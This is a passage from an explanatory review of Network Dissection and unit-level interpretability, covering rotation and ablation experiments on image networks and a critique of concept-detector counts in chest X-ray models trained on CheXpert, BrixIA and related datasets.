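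The same radiologists also marked the most representative point of each finding. For cardiomegaly, pneumothorax and two other categories, more than 90% of these points fell inside the reference outline. Radiologists agree much more on where these findings are than on how far they extend, and IoU depends on the extent. Disagreement of this size can't explain why a unit scores 0.04, but it makes small differences between two units' scores hard to interpret. CheXlocalize leaves out pneumonia because it is a clinical diagnosis, which a radiologist can't outline as such, but "pneumonia" is one of the concepts Khakzar and colleagues count.

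### Concepts that nobody marked

Khakzar and colleagues report 14 concepts, which is the number of categories in Covid-CXR alone. One of those categories, chest tubes, has no masks, and ChestX-ray8 adds six findings that Covid-CXR lacks. Together, the two datasets have annotations for 19 concepts, compared with 1,197 in Broden.

A short list of concepts leaves more units without a name and makes a wrong name more likely. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) by inserting a chest tube to drain the air, so the two often appear together. Suppose a unit responds to the tube, and its one active cell lies inside the pneumothorax box. On a 7-by-7 grid, the unit would score 0.39 for "pneumothorax", nearly ten times the cut-off. It can't be given the correct name, because the probe dataset contains no masks for chest tubes. A model with many such units would appear to recognise pneumothorax,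 but it could miss patients without a tube, who most need the diagnosis.

Other shortcuts do not show up in the scores. Radiographers place metal letters on the X-ray plate to show left and right, and the style and position of these letters vary between hospitals. The letters usually lie near the edge of the image, away from any box, so a unit that responds to them scores close to zero on all 19 concepts. A network could have 50 such units, and they would not change its number of detectors.

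Training could have rewarded some of the 2021 models for learning such cues. Khakzar and colleagues trained them to separate healthy from unhealthy X-rays, using images from NIH, Stanford and Brescia. The Brescia dataset, BrixIA, consists of images of COVID-19 patients, which counted as healthy only if all six zones had a score of zero. A network that recognised these images by their lettering or contrast could therefore lower its training loss without learning anything about lungs. This doesn't show that the networks did so, but a count of named units can't rule it out.

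Adding the hospital as a concept would help only for hospitals that supply a small share of the images. Like a scene label in Broden, a hospital label would cover every pixel of an image. With the activation threshold set on the same images, the best possible score is 0.005 divided by the share of images from that hospital. A unit that responded only to one hospital's images could therefore pass only if they made up less than one eighth of the probe dataset.

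Annotating equipment doesn't guarantee it a fair score, because tubes and lines are narrow. Covid-CXR has outlines of breathing tubes on 13 images, central venous lines on 11 and nasogastric tubes on 10. On a 1,024-pixel image, each cell of a 7-by-7 grid is 146 pixels wide. A straight vertical tube 10 pixels wide fills 7% of the cells it crosses, so a unit that activates in exactly those cells scores 0.07. For a wire 5 pixels wide, an equally good unit scores 0.03, which falls below the cutoff.

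### What newer annotation sets would add

Several newer collections could add to the list of concepts. In VinDr-CXR (2020), radiologists labeled 28 findings and diagnoses, with boxes for those that have a location. These include rib fractures, calcification and an enlarged aorta, none of which is among the 19 concepts. CheXlocalize has outlines instead of boxes and includes support devices such as pacemakers, catheters and chest tubes. Its radiologists were told to ignore heart monitor wires and stickers on the skin, so it would add no examples of monitoring probes to the 26 images on which Covid-CXR marks them.

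Other collections are larger because computer programs annotate them instead of people. Chest ImaGenome, which *Anatomy-Driven Pathology Detection on Chest X-rays* (2023) used for training, covers about 240,000 X-rays and has boxes for 29 regions of the body. A program reads the radiologist's report and attaches each finding to a region. The box shows the region, such as part of a lung, so it may be much larger than the finding. The *CheXmask Database* contains 657,566 anatomical masks that a segmentation model drew on real X-rays, including those in ChestX-ray8 and CheXpert. Each mask has an estimated quality score, so researchers could discard the worst ones before scoring units.

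*RadGenome-Anatomy* (Ye, Meng and colleagues, 2026) has the largest vocabulary, with 210 anatomical structures and 10.8 million masks from 25,692 chest scans. Outlining anatomy by hand takes a radiologist 8 to 10 minutes per X-ray in a standard case, and often involves guesswork because organs overlap in the image. Ye and colleagues avoided this by starting from CT scans, which are three-dimensional and show the organs separately. A segmentation model outlines each structure in the scan, and people review and refine the result. A program then adds up the density along parallel lines through the body to produce an artificial X-ray. It marks a pixel as "heart", for instance, if the line for that pixel passes through the heart at any depth.

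With this set, many units that now have no label would get one. It has 93 classes for bones alone, so a unit that responds to a particular rib or vertebra could get a specific label. But nearly all the structures appear in every image, so the lung calculation applies to them too. In the group that includes skin and muscle, the average mask covers about 40% of the image. If researchers use these images to set the threshold at 0.5%, a unit can score at most 0.0125 for a structure of that size. Small glands cover about 0.6% on average, so the best possible score for one of that size is 0.83. Adding the 210 structures to Network Dissection without changing the threshold would therefore produce detectors for glands and ribs but none for lungs.

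A unit might respond differently to the artificial X-rays than to the hospital images its network trained on, so its name might not be accurate for real patients' X-rays. Ye and colleagues checked the transfer to real X-rays with expert labels, but for segmentation, not for the units of a diagnostic model. The 210 classes describe anatomy, so they would not help name units that respond to lettering or tubes.

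## Experiments that rotate, retrain or disable units

The limits of the annotations affect every network scored on the same images equally, so experiments that change only the network can still be informative. Nearly all of these experiments used networks built for everyday photographs.

### Rotating the units

Before Network Dissection, Szegedy and colleagues had reported that random mixtures of units were as meaningful as single units. If so, there would be little point in naming single units. Bau and colleagues tested the claim in 2017 on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of photographs in 205 scene categories. They replaced the layer's 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them and counted the unique detectors again.

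At each position in an image, the units produce a list of 256 numbers, f. The mixtures are r = Qf, where Q is a random rotation matrix. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying r by the transpose of Q recovers f (Qᵀr = f). If g is the rest of the network, a network that computes g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the same answer as the original for every image.

Suppose there are only two units, one that responds to lamps and one that responds to curtains, and that their values are 8 and 2 on a lamp. A 45-degree rotation changes these to (8 + 2)/√2 = 7.1 and (8 − 2)/√2 = 4.2. On a curtain, the original values are 2 and 8, and the rotated values are 7.1 and −4.2. The first new unit has the same value for both objects, so it can't distinguish them, but the two new values together still can.

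Suppose also that each concept covers 0.5% of the total image area and that the original units match the concepts with an IoU of 1. If a mixture divides its active area evenly among k such concepts, its IoU with each is 1/(2k − 1). This is 0.33 for two concepts and falls to the 0.04 cut-off for 13. A random rotation of 256 units gives each mixture some weight on nearly all of them, so most mixtures should fail the cut-off.

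The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, and the count fell steadily as the rotation grew. In their longer account, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 (365 scene categories) and on ImageNet. The count dropped in both networks, but it dropped more in the Places365 network, which had more detectors before rotation.

They also checked whether a network can learn from rotated units. They froze the lower layers of the Places365 network, reset the top three layers and retrained them, once with the original units as input and once with rotated ones. Accuracy was originally 50.3%, and rose to 51.9% after retraining on the original units and 51.7% on the rotated ones. The small difference is unsurprising, because the first retrained layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so a suitable choice of weights undoes the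 rotation exactly.

The original and rotated networks give identical answers, but the original has five times as many unique detectors. The count therefore can't be a by-product of accuracy or of how much information the layer holds, and must depend on how training distributed that information among the units. Training may favour single units because AlexNet sets negative values to zero separately for each unit, which gives units a role in the computation that random mixtures of them don't have.

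This is strong evidence that some directions are more interpretable than others. It is weaker evidence for the one-unit, one-concept approach, because random mixtures are easy to beat. A carefully chosen combination of units might match a concept better than any single unit does. The count would leave out such a combination, just as it leaves out the information about lamps that is still in the rotated layer.

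Such a loss can be missed when looking only at the images that activate a unit most strongly. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated "head" detector whose top images look highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than the best single unit's.

### Changing the task and the training

If the count depends on how training arranges the information, it should vary with what the network has to learn. Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary supervised networks with 12 self-supervised ones, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as reassembling a shuffled image or predicting the sound that goes with a scene. All but one used AlexNet or a close variant. The AlexNet trained on Places365 had the largest number of unique detectors, while the self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

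The exceptions make sense given what the networks were trained to do. Some object detectors appeared in the network trained to predict sounds, a task that benefits from recognising people and cars. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect when its input contains no colour. Labels don't have to be categories for object detectors to emerge. Many emerged when Zhou and colleagues trained a network from scratch to write captions. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet's single objects.

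Ranked from most to fewest unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, the network designs were ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. DenseNet's high rank is encouraging for the X-ray work, which used a smaller network from the same family. But the designs differ in many ways, including size. The last layer has 256 units in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16 and about 2,000 in the ResNet and DenseNet tested. Wider layers have an advantage in this count, but width can't be the whole explanation, since VGG has fewer units than GoogLeNet and still ranks above it.

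The researchers trained variants of AlexNet on scenes to isolate single causes. Dropout, in the table below, means randomly switching off units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Batch normalisation speeds up training by rescaling each unit's values using their mean and spread over the current batch of images.

| Change to AlexNet | Scene accuracy | Effect on detectors in the last convolutional layer |
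|---|---|---|
| Three restarts from new random weights | About 50.0% each | Similar numbers, both total and unique |
| No dropout in the top layers | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation in every convolutional layer | 50.5% | Significantly fewer |
| 768 units instead of 256, with simpler top layers | About 0.5 points below standard AlexNet | Many more, both total and unique |

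The restarts show that chance differences between training runs are small, which matters when interpreting the other rows. The variant with batch normalisation was slightly more accurate than the baseline but had clearly fewer detectors, so a change that improves accuracy can reduce the number of detectors.

Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its units during training, which would reduce the number of detectors as the random rotation did. Rescaling a finished unit by a positive factor can't change its score, because the activation threshold adjusts to each unit's own values. The loss of detectors must therefore come from what the network learns when it trains with batch normalisation.

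ResNet and DenseNet use batch normalisation throughout and still rank highest. Adding it to AlexNet lowered the number of detectors, but that comparison covered only one design trained on one dataset. Removing it from a ResNet wasn't tested, and the network might gain detectors or train too poorly to form them. The advantages of greater depth and width may also outweigh the loss from batch normalisation. A ranking of designs can't distinguish these possibilities, so the use of batch normalisation isn't enough reason to infer that a network is hard to interpret.

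The researchers made two changes to build the wide AlexNet, and either could have produced the additional detectors. They tripled the width, and they replaced the fully connected top layers with a direct link from the average of each feature map to the scene categories, as in DenseNet. Further widening to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. The researchers suggest that AlexNet may be limited in how many concepts it can separate, or that only a limited number of concepts are useful for recognising scenes.

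The number of detectors also changes during training. In the AlexNet trained on Places205, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the training set. Some units in the last layer changed concept during training, one from roads to cars and another from roads to aeroplanes, but there was no general phase in which units in that layer detected textures first.

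Many units detect a different concept after a network is retrained for a new task. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on Places365. Of its 256 last-layer units, 139 kept their concept. When a network trained on Places365 was fine-tuned on ImageNet, 135 did. Most of the other units switched to a concept that looked similar. Among the 117 that changed after fine-tuning on Places365, the old and new concepts shared a shape in 47 cases, a texture in 31, a colour in 18 and a type of object in 13. For instance, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. X-ray models that start from a network pretrained on other images may therefore have some detectors left over from the earlier task.

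The researchers tested whether networks with more unique object detectors were more useful by using each network's last-layer responses as input for simple classifiers on new datasets. Networks with more detectors tended to do better, but the networks fell into two clusters, supervised and self-supervised, and the gap between the clusters could account for much of the correlation. A ResNet trained on ImageNet did best on a test of recognising human actions, although the same design trained on Places365 had more object detectors.

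### Disabling units

None of these comparisons shows that a network uses its concept detectors. A unit might respond to snow without affecting any prediction. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues tested this by disabling units in a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They set the chosen units' outputs to zero for every image and did not retrain the network.

For each of the 365 scene categories, researchers ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when they disabled each unit alone. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects of disabling them on held-out images, so chance errors in the held-out images couldn't affect the ranking. For "ski resort", the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

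The single-category accuracy comes from a balanced test of whether the network can tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. The all-category accuracy is the share of images the network assigns to the correct one of 365 categories, where guessing gives 0.27%.

| Units left in the layer | "Ski resort" accuracy | All-category accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
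| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Accuracy on the balanced test understates the damage. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, it recognises about 63% of ski resorts at 81.4% accuracy, 28% at 64.0% and only 7% at 53.5%.

Accuracy across all 365 categories barely reflects this, because a single category can contribute at most 0.27 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so disabling the 20 units must also have harmed some other categories.

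The pattern holds beyond ski resorts. On average across all 365 categories, disabling a category's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that category to 53.0%, while disabling the other 492 instead reduced it by only 3.6 points. The network evidently recognises each kind of scene with the help of a small group of units, which differs from one kind of scene to another.

This experiment alone would not validate the names, because the researchers chose the units by their effect on accuracy and looked up the names afterwards. They also counted how many categories had each unit among their four most important (1,460 places in all, or about three per unit). Units that were important to many categories had higher IoU scores than those important to one or none. This is plausible, since snow or trees help to identify many kinds of scene. But it is a correlation across units, and a unit with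 a low score may still be essential to one category.

A more direct test in the same paper used an image generator, a network that produces pictures of churches from random numbers. Bau and colleagues ranked its units by their IoU with "tree". Disabling the top 20 removed 53.3% of the tree pixels in 10,000 generated images. The buildings remained, and the images now showed the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. When they forced 20 "door" units to be active, doors appeared in sensible places such as walls, but hardly ever in trees or the sky. In this network, then, the units matched to an object by IoU helped to draw that object. Other units must also contribute to drawing trees, because nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

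### The dispute over selective units

Two years earlier, a team at DeepMind had reached a conclusion that seemed to undermine the whole approach. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, disabled units in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten categories of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They asked whether units that favour one category matter more than units that respond to many. For each unit, they calculated

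selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite category and μ_rest is its average activity for all the others. A unit that responds to only one category scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 0.

Selective units were no more important than the rest. The correlation between selectivity and the damage from disabling a unit was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, so the more selective units in the CIFAR-10 network tended to matter less. Early layers caused most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues also found that losing units did more damage to networks that had memorised random labels than to networks that had learned real patterns. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, the five that did best on new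 images were more robust to losing units than the five that did worst. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

Batch normalisation lowered selectivity in their CIFAR-10 networks, which agrees with Network Dissection's finding that it lowered the number of detectors in AlexNet. They also argued that networks with more detectors may do better on new datasets simply because they are larger and deeper.

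It is unclear how far the warning applies to Network Dissection, because selectivity for a category differs from overlap with a concept. In a network with 365 scene categories, half of them outdoors, a unit that traces the sky perfectly would have a selectivity of only 0.33 if it were equally active in all the outdoor categories and inactive in the rest. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results may not extend to it.

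The Network Dissection group replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). They confirmed that disabling any one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but found large losses in particular categories. Disabling a "bed" unit in an AlexNet trained on Places365 lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Disabling a "waterfall" unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, disabling the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category.

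The worst of 365 results will look bad even if the changes are random, so this comparison needs a control. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used random mixtures of units, which they made by rotating the layer as in the earlier experiment. Disabling a single unit hurt its worst-hit category more than disabling a mixture did, in both AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet. This is probably the best evidence that units are a meaningful way to divide up these networks, because it repeats the rotation result without using concept masks.

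They also compared the damage with each unit's best IoU. Disabling units that matched a concept well tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but to reduce accuracy on the worst-hit category more. This second relationship was weaker than the one between selectivity and damage to the worst-hit category, perhaps because a concept such as "tree" contributes a little to many categories. They then trained a simple classifier on three AlexNets to predict which category a unit matters to most, and tested it on two other AlexNets. It was right 38.7% of the time when it used the units' concept scores, slightly more often than when it used selectivity. The concept names therefore give information about what units do in the network, although the prediction was wrong for most units.

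The two groups' results are compatible because Morcos and colleagues measured overall performance, while the reply looked at single categories. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), Kanda and colleagues later replicated the original finding. Amjad and colleagues also replicated it for single units, but their results from disabling several units together suggested that selectivity helps. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes that benefit as mild.

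Part of the difficulty is that units can be redundant. If two units carry the same information, disabling either one alone has little effect, so both look unimportant. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a small network in which disabling two units together did more damage than the sum of the two separate losses. The effect also depends on how a unit is disabled. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activity harmed the network more than setting them to zero.

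Leavitt and Morcos avoided these problems by adding a term that penalizes selectivity to the training loss, then checking whether the network still learned well. For an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lose only 2 points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

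A network could lower such a penalty by rotating its units, which would keep the same information in mixtures of units. To check for this, they searched for the most selective combination of units, and found that it also became less selective as the penalty grew. So networks can classify images well without category selectivity in single units or in simple combinations of them. This result is little evidence about whether an ordinary network, trained without the penalty, uses its selective units, and the right way to test that is to disable them.

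Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the importance of class-selective units depends on the layer. They disabled growing numbers of units in a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Disabling selective units did less harm than disabling random ones in the early and middle parts of the network, but more harm in the last part throughout training. This result supports counting detectors in the last convolutional layer, as Network Dissection usually does. The same count in a middle layer may include units that contribute little to the network's performance.

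Ranadive and colleagues also suggest that some selective units in a finished network may be remnants of an early stage of learning. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply in the first few rounds of training and then fell. Suppressing it from the start harmed learning, but suppressing it from the fifth round onwards made little difference.

### Repetitions on chest X-rays

Khakzar and colleagues repeated only the experiments that vary training, comparing models with different pretraining, loss weighting and lengths of training. They used only one network design, so their work can't show whether the ranking of designs holds for X-rays. It also means that the differences between their models can't be due to width or batch normalisation.

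The chest X-ray study used integrated gradients, rather than rotating or disabling units, to find out which units mattered for a prediction. This method scales the units' values up from zero and adds up how strongly the output responds along the way. For the feature maps at the end of DenseNet121, this is almost the same as disabling a unit, since setting one map to zero changes the sum z for a finding by exactly the map's weight times its average. The method therefore shows how much a unit contributed to one patient's score, but not how many patients the model would misdiagnose without that unit. The ski-resort experiment measured the equivalent of the latter for scenes.

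Both missing experiments would be easy to run on these final maps. A researcher could disable the "consolidation" units and check whether the model gets worse at detecting consolidation but not, say, cardiomegaly. A researcher could also rotate the maps without retraining the model, because the reverse rotation can be built into the final weights. If the rotated maps had nearly as many detectors as the originals, the counts reported for X-ray models would mean very little. This is a real possibility, because there are only 19 concepts and some of the boxes are large and easy to match by chance.

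*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) reports the closest removal test on chest X-rays, but in a different kind of network, the transformer. Transformers divide an image into patches and use many "attention heads" to select which patches to draw information from. One of the 144 heads attended mainly to the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, in 123 of 200 X-rays of COVID-19 patients. When the corner was replaced with realistic-looking tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and stayed about the same in the other 77.

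Disabling that head in a model fine-tuned for diagnosis changed the predicted label in 10 of the 200 images. The changes were no more common in images where the head had attended to the corner (4.9%) than in the others (5.2%). Disabling two more heads raised these rates to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network must store information about the text redundantly, in more heads than they had found.

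That is possible, but their results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the text has little influence on the diagnosis. A head can attend to a label without the rest of the network using it, just as a unit can overlap with a concept that the network does not use. Painting out the text and checking whether the predicted diagnosis changes would help decide between the two explanations.

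## Concept detectors found in chest X-ray models

Khakzar and colleagues presented their study at the medical imaging conference MICCAI 2021. It began as a student project. The course plan, Technische Universität München's *Dissection of Covid-19 Prediction Models* (2020), assigned one group of students to train a network on CheXpert and then fine-tune it on BrixIA, and another to set up Network Dissection. The plan also included interpreting the features with clinical partners, but in the published study Khakzar and colleagues named the units by their overlap with annotations.

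The researchers mainly asked whether a network learns the visual patterns of particular findings, such as consolidation, when it is trained only on COVID-19 severity scores or only on labels of which patients are healthy. They also examined how the number of detectors depends on pretraining and on how rare some findings are.

### The models

Every model was a DenseNet121. Some started with weights from a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and others with weights from a network trained on CheXpert. Khakzar and colleagues scored the units against the bounding boxes in ChestX-ray8 and the outlines in Covid-CXR.

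| Training task | Labels for each image | Main result for detectors |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert findings | Yes or no for each finding | 100 with the weighted loss, 65 without |
| BrixIA total severity | One score from 0 to 18 | Fewer than with six zone scores |
| BrixIA zone severity | Six scores from 0 to 3 | More than with the total score |
| Healthy or unhealthy, three collections pooled | One yes or no | Mostly heart-related without the weighted loss |

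For both kinds of severity model, pretraining on CheXpert gave more detectors than pretraining on ImageNet.

Khakzar and colleagues specify a layer only for their method of explaining single predictions, which uses the last convolutional layer. If the detector counts also come from that layer, they cover the 1,024 feature maps at the end of the network, and fewer than a tenth of these units are concept detectors even in the model with 100. Half of the 1,024 maps come from the previous block, and the final convolution adds only 32, so most of the 100 detectors would have to be in maps from earlier layers. The "last layer" therefore covers a wider range of depths here than in AlexNet, where one convolution produces all 256 maps.

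### More detectors from a weighted loss

The weighted loss, which multiplies the penalty for findings that are present, raised the number of detectors from 65 to 100 but did not improve AUC or F1.

Khakzar and colleagues justify the weighting by the rarity of some findings, and give the shares of pneumonia and consolidation as 0.027% and 0.066%. These are almost certainly fractions with a percent sign added by mistake. In *Structured dataset documentation*, Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2021) count 6,039 images labelled positive for pneumonia (2.7%) and 14,783 for consolidation (6.6%) among CheXpert's 223,414 training images. The printed shares would correspond to about 60 and 150 images, probably too few for useful training. The error makes the two findings look a hundred times rarer than they are, but it doesn't affect the detector counts.

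The correct shares also depend on how one reads the reports. Radiologists ruled out pneumonia in only 2,799 of the images. Another 18,770 are labeled "uncertain", and the reports for the remaining 195,806 don't mention pneumonia. The 2.7% figure counts every image without a clear positive label as negative. Counting the uncertain images as positive would raise the share to 11.1%, leaving much less class imbalance for the weighted loss to correct.

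The weight on a pneumonia image is the ratio of other images to pneumonia images in its training batch, so it depends on batch size. By the stricter count, there are 36 other images for every pneumonia image overall. But Irvin and colleagues trained on batches of 16 images, about 65% of which contain no pneumonia image to weight. A single pneumonia image in a batch gets a weight of 15. Averaged over all the batches a pneumonia image could land in, its weight is about 12. For consolidation, the same calculation gives a weight of 9, compared with an overall ratio of 14. Larger batches would bring the weights closer to the overall ratios.

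The lack of improvement in AUC is less puzzling than it may seem. Suppose the true probability that an image shows pneumonia is q, and the penalty for positive images has the weight w. The network minimizes its expected penalty by predicting the p for which

p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q).

The weight multiplies the odds. With w = 12, an image with a true probability of 10% gets a prediction of 57%, and one with a true probability of 20% gets 75%. The predictions rise but the images stay in the same order, so AUC, which depends only on the order, doesn't change. F1 also stays the same if each model gets its own best decision threshold. A real network falls short of this ideal, so weighting could still help or hurt, but a large gain is unlikely.

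A small gain would also be hard to detect on CheXpert's public validation set, which has only eight images with pneumonia. In Irvin and colleagues' tests on this set, the confidence interval around a typical AUC for cardiomegaly ran from 0.769 to 0.888, even though they had combined 30 saved versions of the network.

So the weighted model may be no better at diagnosis, even with one and a half times as many detectors. This fits the AlexNet experiments, where batch normalisation raised accuracy slightly and lowered the number of detectors. The count could measure something real that AUC misses, such as how neatly the network separates the findings from one another, or it could vary for reasons that don't matter clinically. One way to find out would be to test both models on X-rays from a new hospital, since a model that recognises the findings themselves should perform better on images from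 unfamiliar equipment.

### Variety or duplicates

Most of the increase from 65 to 100 detectors has to be repetition rather than a broader understanding of chest X-rays, because Khakzar and colleagues report only 14 concepts. At least 51 of the 65 detectors and 86 of the 100 match a concept that another unit already covers. The weighted model can detect at most 13 concepts that the other model doesn't, so at least 22 of its 35 additional detectors are duplicates. By comparison, 102 detectors covered 64 concepts in the AlexNet layer described earlier.

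Duplicate detectors may still be useful. One "consolidation" unit might respond to dense patches at the base of the lung and another to scattered ones, a distinction the list of concepts doesn't make. The two could also be near copies. Comparing their feature maps image by image would show which is true, without new annotation. A more detailed list of concepts would help more, but someone would have to draw the matching regions on the images, and *CLARiTy* (Statheros, Wang and Klein, 2025) still describes such detailed annotations as scarce.

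### Can severity scores teach a network to recognise consolidation?

In their abstract, Khakzar and colleagues ask about a model "only trained with COVID-19 severity scores", but the severity models with the most detectors had first been trained on CheXpert. CheXpert has 14,783 images labeled positive for consolidation, about three times the total number of images in BrixIA. It also has labels for effusion, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and support devices. A "consolidation" unit in one of these severity models may be left over from the earlier training.

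When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on scenes, more than half of the last-layer units kept their concept. Moving from one set of chest X-rays to another is a much smaller change, so even more units would probably keep theirs.

The models that started from ImageNet are the fair test of severity labels, and Khakzar and colleagues say that severity models struggle without CheXpert pretraining. Severity scores may not contain enough information to make a network separate one finding from another, or 4,700 images may be too few to learn from. Training a model on a random 4,700 images from CheXpert, with their usual labels, would help to distinguish between these explanations. If that model also struggled, the shortage of images would be the more likely cause.

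Dissecting the CheXpert network before and after it trains on severity would also help, because only "consolidation" units that first appear afterwards would be evidence that the severity labels produce detectors. The study supports the claim that detectors are still found in a network after it has been fine-tuned to predict severity, but gives little support to the idea that severity scores alone produce them.

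Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a better case for some implicit learning, though of a different kind, in a companion paper, *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*. They looked for the regions of an X-ray that share the most information with the network's output, and found that a model trained only on total severity had learned how severe the disease was in different regions.

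DenseNet121 makes that fairly easy to learn. Averaging the 49 cells of each feature map before weighting gives the same result as weighting first, so the output is also

z = b + (1/49) × Σ s(c),

where b is a constant and s(c) is the weighted sum of all the units' values in cell c. Each cell in effect has a severity score of its own, and the prediction is their average plus a constant. The BrixIA total is a sum over six lung zones. The network and the label have nearly the same structure, so scoring each part of the lung is the natural solution. It doesn't require separate units for consolidation and ground-glass opacity, since one unit for "pale lung" would do much of the work.

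### Why six scores give more detectors than one

Models trained on the six zone scores had more detectors than those trained on the total score. The zone scores are more detailed labels, since six zones with four possible scores each allow 4,096 combinations, while the total has only 19 possible values. For example, a total of 6 could mean severe disease in two zones or mild disease in all six.

A second possible reason would make the result less impressive. If the zone models keep the standard design, all six outputs use the same 1,024 averages, which discard the position of each response. A unit that responds equally to a pale patch on either side of the chest has the same average in both cases, so it can't indicate which lung is affected. To predict different scores for the left and right lungs, the network needs units that are more active on one side.

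Training on zones therefore pushes units to specialize by position. A unit specialized for the left side would overlap well with the outline of the left lung and could be mistaken for a "left lung" detector, although it might respond only to disease there. Nearly all the left lung outlines come from images of patients with COVID-19 or another suspected pneumonia, so the probe dataset is of little use for distinguishing a lung detector from a disease detector. Scoring the unit on outlined healthy lungs would distinguish them.

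### Healthy or unhealthy

In the second main experiment, the network learned only to separate healthy from unhealthy X-rays, and without the weighted loss most of its detectors were related to the heart. The two heart-related concepts in the vocabulary are "cardiomegaly", which comes from the boxes in ChestX-ray8, and "cardiomediastinum" (the heart and the tissue between the lungs), which the radiologists outlined in all 100 images of Covid-CXR.

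An enlarged heart is a good clue that a patient is ill, so a network could well learn to detect it from these labels. But it is also the easiest finding to match by accident, because its bounding boxes are large and always in about the same place.

The heart looks larger on a typical bedside X-ray, where the beam enters from the front. Hospitals take these X-rays mostly of patients who are too ill to stand, so knowing that an image is a bedside X-ray would be a useful clue to illness. A unit that responds to a large heart shadow might help the network recognise these images. Garbin and colleagues note that CheXpert records the direction of the beam for frontal images, so a researcher could check whether such a unit still separates large hearts from normal ones when the direction is the same in every image.

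A network can also do better on the pooled labels by recognising the hospital. Only 10% of the training images in CheXpert, which come from Stanford, have the label "no finding", so a network that called every Stanford image unhealthy would be right nine times out of ten. Support devices are a fairly weak clue that an image is unhealthy, since they appear in 39% of the images with no finding and in 53% of the rest.

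Chest X-ray networks can do well on the wrong evidence. Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, removed the lungs from the images and found that their models were still highly accurate, which led them to question what role the different data sources had played. The same test would suit the pooled model of Khakzar and colleagues. If that model could still separate healthy from unhealthy patients with the heart and lungs blanked out, its heart detectors would matter little to the diagnosis, however well they matched the outlines.

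The answer to the second question is mixed. A network with only two labels does form units that match a medical concept, but in the unweighted model those units mostly match one large organ that is visible in every chest X-ray.

### Changes during training

Khakzar and colleagues also dissected models at different points in training and found that the detectors changed from one epoch (a full pass through the training images) to another. A single count of detectors therefore describes a model as it was when training stopped.

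Epochs differ in size between datasets, which complicates comparisons. One epoch of CheXpert contains as many images as about 48 epochs of BrixIA. In the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues followed through training, object detectors began to appear after about 2.6 million images. Reaching that number would take 11 or 12 epochs of CheXpert but about 545 of BrixIA. The comparison is rough because that AlexNet started from random weights and the X-ray models did not. Still, it suggests that a severity model may not have trained for long enough to form detectors of its own.

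Researchers usually choose when to stop training based on accuracy. Irvin and colleagues, for instance, saved their networks every 4,800 steps and kept those with the best average AUC. If AUC barely changes while the number of detectors rises or falls, the number of detectors in the chosen network is more or less random. Two models should be compared over a range of epochs to see whether one consistently has more detectors.

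### The missing controls

The study gives one count per model, without repeated training runs or error bars. If each of the 1,024 units passed or failed independently, two equally good models would typically differ by roughly 12, so the gap between 65 and 100 would be larger than expected from chance. But units in a network are not independent. One change early in training can affect dozens of them, and duplicates tend to pass or fail together, so the true spread could be much wider. The three restarts of AlexNet gave similar counts, which is reassuring, but they covered only one design trained on scenes. Irvin and colleagues ran each of their CheXpert models three times, so repeated runs were feasible for at least some groups.

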